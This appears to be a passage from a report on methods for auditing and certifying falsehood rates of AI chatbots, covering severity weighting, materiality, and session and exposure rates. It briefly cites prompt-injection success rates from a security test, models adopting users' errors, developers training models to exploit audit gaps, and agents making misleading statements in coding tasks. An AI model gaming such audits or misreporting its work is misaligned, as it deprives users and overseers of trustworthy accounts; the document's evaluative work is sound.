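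Evans and colleagues share some of this concern. They warn that political interests could capture the certifier and use it for censorship or propaganda, and they suggest having several certifiers or a decentralised system like Wikipedia. Defenders of the proposal add that any institution will make some conspicuous mistakes, so people should judge this one by its whole record against the alternatives. They also point out that most questions people ask are not controversial, and AI systems could improve a great deal on those alone. The critics reply that with several standards, companies and users will favour the ones that suit them, which need not be the most accurate.

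The critics seem right about what a certifier measures. But a low rate under a good standard is strong evidence that few claims are false, if developers haven't trained the model to exploit the standard's gaps. The proposed name is less convincing, because in ordinary English "credible" can also describe a persuasive liar. A certificate could avoid both words by stating that "the listed evidence contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims".

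### Contested questions

Where experts disagree, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising overconfidence. "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" would count as negligent. A model could instead say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, but that many people read the evidence differently. This is a sensible rule, and much better than marking a claim true wherever there is legitimate disagreement, as the raters for *NewsBench* do. Under their rule, two models could contradict each other and both pass.

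People also disagree about which questions are open. Whether qualified reviewers still disagree after seeing the same evidence is a better test than whether the public disagrees. If a certifier treated a claim as unsettled just because part of the public disputed it, it would have to count false claims about vaccines and evolution as unsettled.

Whether a politically disputed statement counts as false often depends on how strictly the reviewer reads it. "There were no guns in the crowd" is false if one person had a gun, but a generous reader will take it to mean there were hardly any. A reviewer who reads one party's statements strictly and the other's generously can make either side look dishonest without getting any fact wrong. The certifier should therefore write down before the audit how to read words like "no" and "never", and should hide from reviewers which model made the claim. It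 also helps to choose reviewers with different political views, as *NewsBench* does for its expert panels.

A model can also be right when the official consensus is wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, and in 2021 it accepted that the virus could spread through the air. An auditor who relied on the WHO in March 2020 would have marked the correct claim that the virus could spread through the air as false. Consensus should remain a standard, because most claims that contradict a scientific consensus are wrong. But auditors should treat an official position as a summary of the evidence and let stronger evidence outweigh it.

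*NewsBench* gives its raters the date of each response so that they judge it by what was known at the time. It seems fair not to count a claim as false if the best evidence supported it when the model made it, or if later evidence shows it was true. Evans and colleagues' standard likewise excuses errors that no AI system of the day could have caught. The resulting rate will be slightly lower than the true share of false claims, and the certificate should mention this.

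### Two verdicts or three

An auditor can label every claim "true" or "false", or allow a third verdict, "unsettled". Using only two labels gives a single rate, but someone has to decide whether doubtful claims count as true or false, and *NewsBench* and VeriScore make opposite choices. The human annotators in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* could choose "cannot tell from evidence", but the researchers merged this label with "not supported" to match the checker. When these labels are merged, readers can't tell whether a model contradicts the evidence or makes claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

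*OpenFC* (2026) divides the doubtful claims further. Its checker labels a claim "not enough information" if the evidence is too thin, indirect or vague, and "conflicting evidence" if credible sources disagree about its main point. The two labels call for different responses from the auditor, because more searching may settle a claim with thin evidence but is less likely to settle one on which credible sources conflict.

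Checkers may overuse a third verdict instead of deciding hard cases, as the small model did in 15 cases where it had complete evidence. AI checkers have also been poor at recognising claims that really are unsettled. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

Even so, three verdicts are better for a certificate. The certifier can detect overuse of "unsettled" by mixing in claims with known answers, as Huang and colleagues did, and counting how many are marked unsettled. A forced choice between true and false hides the same uncertainty in the falsehood rate, where nobody can measure it.

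### What the certificate has to name

The certificate should list the sources the auditor may use, with a cutoff date and a limit on how much searching each claim gets. "Reliable sources" is too vague, because people disagree about which sources are reliable. *NewsBench* flags news outlets whose editorial independence is compromised by state control, such as Russia's RT and Qatar's Al Jazeera. It does not flag the BBC or Deutsche Welle, which it treats as independent despite their state funding. In a test on new citations, independent experts' agreement on this flag was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A published list at least lets critics see and challenge such decisions.

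The standard of truth should rank sources in case they conflict, and the ranking should depend on the subject. For a drug dose, the regulator's current label could come first, followed by clinical guidelines and then textbooks. For a claim about an agent's own actions, a complete log should outrank everything else. A newer source should usually replace an older one of the same kind, unless it copies an error from elsewhere.

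The burden of proof determines how to label a claim when the evidence falls short. A reasonable default is to mark a claim true only if the evidence supports every part of it, false only if the evidence contradicts some part, and unsettled otherwise. *OpenFC* marks a claim refuted if the evidence contradicts its "core content" or shows it to be materially false in a key respect. This rule would let minor errors through, so it doesn't suit a certificate that counts them.

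The burden of proof can also depend on how complete the source is. If a model cites a court case that is missing from a complete register of that court's decisions, the claim is false. The same is true if an agent reports running a test that isn't in its log. But if a search finds nothing about a claim on a village's history, that shows very little, and the claim should stay unsettled.

Finally, the certificate should explain how to appeal a verdict. Huang and colleagues' procedure is a good model. A challenger submits a different verdict with evidence, a reviewer compares it with the reasons on file, and any accepted change produces a new numbered version of the verdicts. Every published score includes the number of the version it used. The reviewer shouldn't work for the developer or be the person who gave the original verdict.

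Appeals will lower the rate if only developers make them, because a developer has no reason to challenge a verdict of "true". In the example audit, a successful appeal against one of the three verdicts of "false" would reduce the pooled claim rate from 3/40 (7.5%) to 2/40 (5%). If one of the 37 accepted claims was false, nobody would have asked for a review. The certifier should let outsiders appeal as well, and recheck a random sample of accepted claims whenever it reviews rejected ones.

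## Weighting falsehoods by severity

A wrong middle initial and a wrong drug dose each count as one falsehood in every rate calculated so far, although the first is a nuisance and the second could kill somebody. The example audit has a minor falsehood in response B and a major and a critical one in response C. The pooled claim rate is 7.5%, and it would be the same if all three had been trivial.

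### Three designs

Let m be the number of claims, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the numbers of minor, major and critical falsehoods. An auditor can ignore the minor ones, report a rate for each class, or multiply each count by a severity weight and add the results.

| Design | Formula | Example audit |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | (f₂ + f₃) / m | 2/40 = 5% |
| Separate limits | f₁/m, f₂/m and f₃/m | 2.5%, 2.5% and 2.5% |
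| Weighted sum | (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃) / m | (1 + 5 + 25)/40 = 0.775 |

The weights of 1, 5 and 25 come from the translation industry.

Counting only errors above a severity threshold keeps the result a percentage that buyers can read. OpenAI did this when it reported only major errors per response for GPT-5. In the example audit, one response in four contains a major or critical error, and two in four contain an error of any severity. But when the threshold is applied to claims, the denominator still includes claims too unimportant to produce a major error. If only 16 of the 40 claims mattered to the user, the model got 2 of those 16 wrong, or 12.5%, and the 5% rate across all 40 claims badly understates the risk. Fixing this would mean grading the true claims for importance too, but counting responses instead of claims mostly avoids the problem.

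A certificate with separate limits might allow 3% minor, 0.5% major and 0.01% critical falsehoods. The example model would meet the first limit and fail the other two. Nobody has to decide how many minor falsehoods are as bad as a critical one, because the certificate never adds them together. But buyers can't easily rank two models if one has fewer major falsehoods and the other has fewer critical ones.

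The weighted sum gives a ranking, but its result is hard to interpret. The 0.775 is the average number of penalty points per claim, so it can exceed 1. An auditor could divide the 31 points by the worst possible total, 40 × 25 = 1,000, and report 3.1%. That figure looks like a falsehood rate but is less than half the actual rate.

A bigger problem is that a model with minor errors in 31 of its 40 claims, a falsehood rate of 77.5%, would also score 31 points, the same as the example model. Whether that is fair depends on how many minor errors should count as much as one major error.

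### What makes an error material

Setting a threshold requires a test of which errors are serious enough to count. Lawyers and accountants call such errors "material" and have argued about the test for decades.

American securities law forbids companies to seek shareholders' votes with documents that are false or misleading about a material fact. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's shareholders had approved the sale of the company's assets to National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC. One shareholder sued, partly because the documents left out that National's president chaired TSC's board. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this test too weak and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the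 fact important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder doesn't have to prove that anyone would have voted differently.

The Court also judged each omission against the "total mix" of information. The documents had disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees on a board of ten, so the president's extra title wasn't so obviously important that a court could rule it material without a trial. An auditor can similarly treat a wrong closing time as less severe if the response also gives the correct timetable and tells the user to rely on that.

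The Court rejected the weaker test because companies liable for leaving out anything that might matter would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". A certificate with a very low threshold would give chatbot developers a similar reason to overload users with caveats.

Advertising law judges falsehoods, like misleading truths, by their likely effect on what consumers do. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC equates this effect with likely injury and presumes that some claims are material, including those that significantly involve health or safety. This presumption would save auditors a lot of argument. The FTC also presumes that anything an advertisement expressly states is material, since a business wouldn't promote a feature it thought customers didn't care about. That reasoning doesn't apply to chatbots, which provide many details that users didn't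 ask for.

Many financial auditors treated a misstatement of less than 5% as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as theft by senior managers. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), guidance from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), accepts the 5% rule only as a first step. A smaller misstatement can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, conceals an unlawful transaction or increases the managers' pay. Materiality also depends on how precisely an amount can be measured, so an error that would be serious in a company's unpaid bills, which it can add up, may be trivial in its estimate of what a lawsuit will cost.

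The size of an error is a poor guide to its severity. If a model understates the income limit for a benefit by 1%, some readers who qualify will not apply, but almost nobody will do anything differently if it overstates the age of the universe by 100 million years.

A workable test for a falsehood audit combines these approaches. The auditor replaces the false claim with the true one and asks whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person who asked the question would consider the difference important in deciding what to do. A wrong middle initial in a short biography would usually be immaterial, but it would be material if the user had asked for the name to put on a visa application. Graders can presume that false claims about health, safety, money and legal rights are material, and must give a reason for any exception.

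### Weights from the translation industry

Translation buyers have long had to trade small errors against large ones. Many use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for classifying and scoring translation errors. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe its four default levels:

- Neutral (0 points): a matter of preference, or an error that isn't the translator's fault.
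- Minor (1 point): limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is.
- Major (5 points): a serious effect on any of these, or a significant change in meaning.
- Critical (25 points): the whole text is unfit for its purpose, or the error risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

The basic score subtracts the penalty points per word from 1. *LQM* (2026), a recent variant, still uses weights of 1, 5 and 25:

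score = max(0, 100 × (1 − penalty points / words))

One critical error in a 25-word sentence lowers the score to 0, and more errors can't lower it further. Dividing by word count is easier to defend for a translation than for a chatbot's answer, because evaluators usually count the words in the source text, which the translator can't lengthen.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) gave minor errors a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell the systems apart. This is a sensible way to choose weights for a research competition, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one. They left out the critical level because they expected raters to find the line between major and critical errors highly subjective.

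*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) also chose weights by the stability of the ranking, measured by a rank correlation where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.27 when critical errors were weighted at 10 points and 0.05 when they were weighted at 25. Both values are low, and neither measures the harm that errors cause.

Other translation buyers use different severity multipliers. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets them at 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1:3:30. For an error type with a weight of 1, a single critical error in a 1,500-character sample lowers the mark from 100 to 0, while a single major error lowers it to 90.

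The table applies four sets of weights to the example audit and to two invented models that wrote the same number of claims. Model P made one critical error, and model Q made six major ones.

| Minor : major : critical | Example audit | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 : 5 : 10 | 16 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 : 5 : 25 | 31 | 25 | 30 |
| 1 : 3 : 30 | 34 | 30 | 18 |

P is better under the first three sets of weights, but Q is better under the European Parliament's. The two models' answers can't determine which set of weights is right.

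In translation, the buyer can reasonably set the acceptable error rate because the buyer lives with the errors. Lommel and colleagues describe one client who accepts five penalty points per thousand words in a legal translation and another who accepts 28 in technical help for users. But a certified model's errors mostly harm users who never negotiated anything. Developers would prefer low weights for the errors their own models make, and a certifier has no special knowledge of how many wrong dates are as bad as one wrong dose.

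One could base the weights on expected harm, which is the chance that a reader acts on an error multiplied by the loss if they do. Suppose one reader in ten acts on a wrong dose and loses the equivalent of £10,000, while one in a hundred acts on a wrong middle initial and loses £5. The expected losses are £1,000 and 5p, a ratio of 20,000 to 1. Real values would be very hard to estimate, but this invented example suggests that 25 to 1 may be far too low for medical advice.

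A thousand-word translation whose only error is critical has 25 penalty points, so it would pass the technical-help client's limit of 28 even though the error may make the whole text unusable. For this reason, many translation buyers fail any text with a critical error, whatever its total. A certificate that uses a weighted sum needs a similar rule, or at least a separate limit for critical falsehoods.

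### Severity in clinical notes

The largest graded study of AI errors in medical notes is probably *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote notes from transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations under 18 different set-ups, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Fifty doctors helped check the notes. Two reviewed each sentence against the transcript, and a clinician with over 20 years' experience settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

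| | All | Major | Major, as a share of all errors of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (0.65%) | 44% |
| Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (0.58%) | 17% |

These notes would fail a 1% limit on hallucinated sentences if every error counted, but would pass if only major errors did. Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations overall, but only about three times as common among major errors.

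Grading falsehoods by severity changes the conclusion in some comparisons between set-ups but not in others. A revised prompt reduced both major and minor omissions compared with the original, but it slightly increased hallucinations, most of them minor. A plain count of falsehoods would have ranked the better prompt lower. In another comparison, the model extracted facts from the transcript before writing the note, and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29. Both kinds increased about sixfold, so grading added little.

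Grading by severity can also mislead if only one side of a comparison is graded. Asgari and colleagues report that they brought major errors below previously reported rates for human note-takers. The human estimate they quote is at least one error and four omissions per note, from work that did not assess the effect on patient safety. Comparing that estimate with only the AI's major errors would make the AI look better than it should. When errors of any severity are counted, the AI notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions across all the set-ups, which is well below the human estimate for errors and about the same for omissions.

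The severity of a typical error varies between studies. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, used the same major/minor rule and classed 10 of 19 hallucinations as major, including five of the six fabrications. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that inventing a fact is often a more serious error than distorting one.

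A finer severity scale shows how quickly the rate falls as the threshold rises. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reviewers graded problems in 356 AI-drafted notes from 1 to 5, where 4 and 5 meant potentially serious or imminent harm if the clinician didn't correct the draft. The table adds up the published counts.

| Lowest severity that counts | Notes with a hallucination | Notes with an omission |
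|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 (11.5%) | 64 (18.0%) |
| 2 | 33 (9.3%) | 36 (10.1%) |
| 3 | 23 (6.5%) | 19 (5.3%) |
| 4 | 9 (2.5%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| 5 | 3 (0.8%) | 3 (0.8%) |

The hallucination rate for the same notes could be 11.5% or 0.8%, depending on the severity threshold. Omissions are more common than hallucinations at the two lowest thresholds. Hallucinations are slightly more common at the next two, though a difference of nine notes to seven could easily be due to chance.

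Most studies don't grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one analysed the potential harm to patients. The checklist also notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Without severity grades, a reader can't tell whether a model at the top of that range makes dangerous errors or only minor ones. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* avoids this problem by giving each product an "Impact Score" for the severity of its errors alongside a general score for the quality of its notes.

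### Severity in news answers

The threshold also matters outside medicine. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer had no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant.

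| What counts as a faulty answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue | 81% |
| A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| A significant issue with sourcing | 31% |
| A significant issue with accuracy | 20% |
| A significant issue with context | 14% |

The key findings in the EBU (2025) press release include the 45% but not the 81%. This is a fair choice for a headline, but neither figure is a falsehood rate, because an answer can be entirely true and still cite the wrong page. The 20% for accuracy is much closer to one. Gemini's 76% for significant issues, about double the figure for any other assistant, came mostly from sourcing.

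The assistants were free versions from mid-2025, so the levels are out of date. The questions also asked the assistants to use the participating broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave them more chances to make sourcing errors than an ordinary question would.

### Readers, graders and small errors

One objection to severity grading is that the same error can be trivial for one reader and disastrous for another. A pharmacist would notice that a dose is ten times too high, but a parent might not. The FTC deals with this by judging a claim from the point of view of a reasonable member of its target audience. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and one aimed at terminally ill people by how the advertisement would affect them. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, also notes that an error can be critical in one translation project and minor in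 another, and concludes that there is no universal metric.

An auditor can therefore grade each error by how serious it would be for the person who asked, using any details about them in the conversation. If there are none, the auditor can consider the people who usually ask such questions. This answers most of the objection, but it means that severity grades apply only to the use that was audited. A hospital shouldn't rely on grades from an audit of a homework helper, even if both use the same model.

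Disagreement between graders is harder to handle. Lommel and colleagues argue that linguists disagree about the severity of individual errors because language is ambiguous, not because they are badly trained, and that they agree more on larger samples. In accounting, the SEC bulletin mentions one study that found auditors differed in their judgements of materiality. A certifier can use few severity classes, publish worked examples, and have two people grade each error and a third break ties, as in the study of clinical notes.

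Some designs also tolerate disagreement better than others. The table changes one grade at a time in the example audit.

| Change | Weighted sum | Claims with a major or critical error | Responses with a major or critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 5% | 25% |
| The critical error becomes major | 11 | 5% | 25% |
| The major error becomes minor | 27 | 2.5% | 25% |
| The minor error becomes major | 35 | 7.5% | 50% |

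A single dispute about the critical error cuts the weighted sum by almost two thirds but doesn't change the threshold rates. Those rates change only when graders disagree about the line between minor and major. This is a strong argument for using a threshold instead of a weighted sum, because a weighted sum puts the largest weights on the rarest errors, where a single verdict matters most.

The certifier should choose the graders itself, because a developer grading its own model would have a reason to call a doubtful error minor. All the researchers in the clinical-notes study worked at Tortus AI, according to Asgari and colleagues' preprint, and they were testing the company's own system. They reduced this risk by having outside doctors grade the errors.

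Severity grading can hide large numbers of small errors. If only errors above a severity threshold count, a model that got half its dates wrong by a year could have a falsehood rate of zero. The SEC bulletin requires auditors to consider misstatements both individually and together, because several small ones can make the accounts as a whole misleading. Similarly, a shopping assistant that understates one seller's prices by 1% makes only a minor error each time, but if it does this consistently, it steers customers to that seller. Graders should be able to mark such a pattern as material even if none of the individual errors is.

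Readers also lose patience with repeated small errors. A large translation buyer told Lommel and colleagues that one major error might be enough to fail a one-page sample, but that a seven-page sample should fail at three or four major errors, not seven. A fixed limit per page was too strict for short samples and too lenient for long ones.

The simplest protection is to keep an unweighted count with its own limit. This count requires no judgement about harm, so two auditors are more likely to agree on it, and it stays comparable from year to year if the certifier revises the severity classes. The certificate for the example audit would show that 50% of responses contain a falsehood, 25% contain a material one and 25% contain a critical one. The same response accounts for both 25% figures.

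The certifier should also publish the number of errors in each class so that users can apply their own weights. A hospital could then count a critical error as a thousand minor ones, while a publisher of quiz books could give every error the same weight.

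## Counting over sessions, users and exposure

A hospital can count a critical error as a thousand minor ones, but the result is still a rate per claim or per response. A nurse who asks a chatbot ten questions during a shift may care more about the chance that at least one answer contains a falsehood. Someone who gives an agent a long task wants to know whether the finished work contains one. In the example audit, response B in session 1 and response C in session 2 each contain a falsehood, so the rate is 100% of sessions, 50% of responses and 7.5% of claims.

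### Three wider rates

Let rᵢ be the number of people who received response i, which contains mᵢ claims, fᵢ of them false.

| Rate | Formula | Example audit |
|---|---|---|
| Session any-falsehood rate | Sessions with at least one false claim / all sessions | 2/2 = 100% |
| User rate over a period | Users who received at least one false claim / all users active in the period | 100%, whether the sessions came from one user or two |
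| Exposure rate | Σrᵢfᵢ / Σrᵢmᵢ | 3/40 = 7.5%, if each response had one reader |

If 5% of responses contain a falsehood and errors are independent, a session of ten responses has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of containing none. The other 40% of sessions contain at least one. The figure falls when errors cluster, as it does for claims within a response. Suppose 100 sessions of ten responses each include 50 faulty responses in total:

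| Where the 50 faulty responses are | Sessions with a falsehood |
|---|---|
| No session has more than one | 50% |
| Spread independently | About 40% |
| Five in each of ten sessions | 10% |
| Ten in each of five sessions | 5% |

Falsehoods are likely to cluster somewhat, because people tend to stay on one subject for a whole session. A model that knows little about a village will probably get several questions about it wrong. The auditor therefore has to count faulty sessions directly.

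Over a month, the user rate can become too high to be informative. If 5% of responses contained a falsehood and errors were independent, someone who received 100 responses a month would have a 99.4% chance of receiving at least one falsehood in that time. To keep that chance to 2%, only about one response in 5,000 could contain a falsehood. The user rate is more useful for rare, serious errors. If one response in 10,000 contains a critical falsehood, the same person has a 1% chance of receiving one in a month and an 11% chance in a year. A certificate with a user rate should specify the amount of use as well as the period, because heavy users are more likely to receive an error.

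A user rate also requires records that follow each person over time, which raises privacy problems that a sample of separate responses mostly avoids. A panel of volunteers could help, but volunteers may not use the chatbot the way other people do.

Security testers already publish figures for the chance of at least one failure. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test by the security company Gray Swan of whether hostile instructions hidden in outside material could take over the model. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For simulated conversations about mental health, however, OpenAI reports the share of messages that comply with its policies. If 95% of messages complied and each conversation had ten messages, anywhere from 5% to 50% of conversations could contain a violation.

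### What happens in later turns

The 40% figure is calculated as if the tenth response were as reliable as the first. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tested how error rates change over a conversation. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three responses. Outside coding, the tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and an AI judge looked the sources up. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support it.

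| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These models are about a year old, and Fan and colleagues chose the questions to be hard. The figures also aren't falsehood rates, because a true claim with the wrong page number in its citation counts as a hallucination.

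The averages mix two units. The legal, research and medical rows give the share of claims that failed, while the coding row gives the share of responses with at least one failure. Leaving out coding increases Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5.2-thinking with web search from 8 percentage points to 15.

Hallucination rates rose in later turns in the three subjects that required citations. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references in the first response recurred later, depending on the model. This partly supports their explanation, but most wrong references didn't recur, and the follow-up questions may have been harder. In coding, the rate fell as conversations moved from a broad request to a narrow one, such as fixing a single function. An auditor can't assume that a rate measured on opening questions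 applies to the rest of the session.

The benchmark doesn't provide a session rate either. To limit costs, the judge checked at most five claims per response outside coding, so a conversation with no detected error could still contain one. But if 30% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, 99.5% of conversations would have an error among their 15 checked claims. On questions this hard, the session rate would be close to 100% for every model, so readers couldn't use it to distinguish between models.

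### Counting rules within a session

Suppose response D repeated the critical falsehood from response C. Counting it again in D would raise the pooled claim rate to 4/41, or 9.8%, and the share of faulty responses to 75%. Counting it twice seems right for these rates, because the user might copy or forward D alone. But if the certificate also gives the number of falsehoods per session, the auditor should count the repeated falsehood only once there, since the user has acquired one false belief.

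A falsehood that the model later corrects should still count in the response where it appeared, because the user may have already acted on it or left before the correction. But if corrections didn't improve any reported figure, developers would have less reason to train models to make them. A certificate can solve this by also reporting the share of sessions that end with an uncorrected falsehood. If the model had corrected both of C's errors in D, this share would be 50%, while the session any-falsehood rate would stay at 100%.

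A later response should count as a correction only if it identifies the mistake. If a model states one dose and later a different one without comment, the user has to guess which is right. The auditor should also record whether the correction came unprompted, because a user who asks "are you sure?" already has some doubt.

A user's false claim counts against the model if the user could reasonably take the model's reply as confirmation. If a user mentions Verdi's thirty operas, the reply "Yes, Verdi wrote thirty operas" counts, but "You mentioned thirty operas" doesn't, because it only reports what the user wrote. If the model merely leaves a false assumption uncorrected, that belongs in the separate judgement on misleading responses. The auditor shouldn't penalise a model for relying on what users say about their own lives, such as their age, because the model usually has no way to check.

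There is good evidence that models adopt users' mistakes. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on three clinical benchmarks. Presenting the possible answers over several turns, instead of all at once, reduced accuracy and the models' tendency to abstain when offered wrong suggestions. The average reduction was up to 30%, reaching 65% in certain models. Models that had first abstained switched to wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate as to right ones. A model that replaces a true claim with the user's false one has added a falsehood, even if it apologises and calls the change a correction.

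An agent may write hundreds of notes, commands and drafts before it reports back. A practical rule is to count a false claim if it reaches somebody. This includes claims in the final message, in delivered files and in emails sent along the way, but not a mistaken private note that the agent later fixes. OpenAI's test for misleading statements in coding tasks covers only the final message, which suits a test of the agent's report but would miss a false statement in an email to a customer. If one agent gives another false information, the auditor should log it separately, since it may cause a wrong action even if no person reads it.

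Longer sessions are more likely to contain a falsehood. If 5% of responses contain one and errors are independent, about 23% of five-response sessions and 40% of ten-response sessions will contain at least one. A model could therefore have a worse session rate just because people talk to it for longer. The simplest remedy is to compare sessions of similar length, for example by reporting one rate for sessions of up to three responses and another for sessions of four to ten.

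The definition also has to specify when a session ends. If the developer started a new session after every response, the example audit's session rate would fall from 100% to 50% without any change in the text. Ending a session after a fixed period of inactivity would work for most conversations. For an agent, the session should last until the task ends, even if the software restarts.

### Falsehoods that reach many people

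Most chatbot answers have one reader, but a search engine might store an AI summary and show it to everyone who asks the same question. Suppose one response in the example audit went to 100 people and each of the others went to one:

| Response with 100 readers | False share of claims received | Share of received responses with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 50% |
| A | 3/238 = 1.3% | 2/103 = 1.9% |
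| B | 102/2,020 = 5.0% | 101/103 = 98% |
| C | 201/535 = 38% | 101/103 = 98% |
| D | 3/1,327 = 0.2% | 2/103 = 1.9% |

The model wrote the same text in every row. When B has 100 readers, the claim figure falls but the response figure nearly doubles, because only one of B's 20 claims is false but all its readers receive it. An exposure rate therefore needs a unit, like the other rates.

The definition also needs a rule for counting repeat readers. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* distinguishes views from viewers, so someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but one viewer. Counting people seems better for a falsehood rate, because someone who rereads the same false summary is rarely misled anew each time.

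The same error can also reach many people through separate conversations. If 10,000 people ask when a bridge opened and the model gets it wrong each time, a test that includes the question once counts one error. A random sample of real responses reflects this repetition because it is more likely to include questions that many people ask.

Social media companies have measured exposure to rule-breaking content this way for years. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter its sample, and compared the result to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook's parent company, Meta, calls the measure prevalence:

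prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated views of all content

YouTube's version is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. One person watching a video for any length of time counts as a view. The rate was between 0.17% and 0.20% in each quarter from early 2020 to early 2021. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) gives the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook as 0.02% to 0.03% in the last quarter of 2021. The two rates aren't comparable, because YouTube's covers nearly all its rules and Facebook's covers only hate speech.

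A count of the bad content a company catches leaves out whatever it missed. Facebook (2021) preferred prevalence for this reason, though it noted that its own systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed. A chatbot developer's count of the falsehoods its filters block likewise omits the ones they miss. Measuring exposure no longer requires people to label every item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples views daily, has a language model label them, and checks the model on items whose correct labels are known.

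### What outside assessors checked

Both companies have had outsiders examine their figures. The accounting firm Ernst & Young concluded that Meta's metrics for late 2021 were fairly stated, but it gave no assurance about whether Meta had identified violating posts correctly. In *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned and paid for, the MIT statistician Barnett (2021) found YouTube's sampling "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". Barnett didn't evaluate the quality of the human reviewers' decisions and had no access to the underlying data.

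These assessments are useful, but similar ones would not be enough for a falsehood certificate. An assessor could confirm that the developer sampled responses and did the arithmetic correctly without establishing whether the claims judged "false" were false, so a certifier also has to check the verdicts.

Changes in the rules can also change an exposure rate. Google's *Transparency Report* says that YouTube's rate will rise if its guidelines expand to cover a new type of content, and that the rate excludes spam. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) says that its bullying figure covers only cases the company can identify without more information. As with unverifiable claims, leaving out the hard cases may make the figure too low.

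Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* reports the broader criticism that prevalence can hide the amount of violating content. In leaked documents, Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. This is compatible with a very low prevalence, because prevalence is a share of all views, not of hate speech. A low rate can also leave a large total. If a chatbot produced a billion responses a day and 0.1% were faulty, users would receive a million faulty responses a day.

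People can mistake a rate per view for a rate per person. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) describes prevalence as "the likelihood that someone sees" violating content that the company missed, but the formula gives the chance that a single view contains such content. If 0.055% of views showed bullying and views were independent, someone with 2,000 views in a week would have a 67% chance of seeing bullying at least once.

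Surveys can measure experience per person. In the third quarter of 2021, Meta put the prevalence of bullying on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06% of views. In an internal survey, 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds reported being bullied, ostracised or gossiped about, according to Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*. The comparison is rough because gossip and exclusion don't always break Meta's rules. The 11% may also be too high. In documents released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023), the whistleblower Arturo Béjar warns that the figures for each age group are unadjusted and that only people who reported a recent bad experience went on to the later questions.

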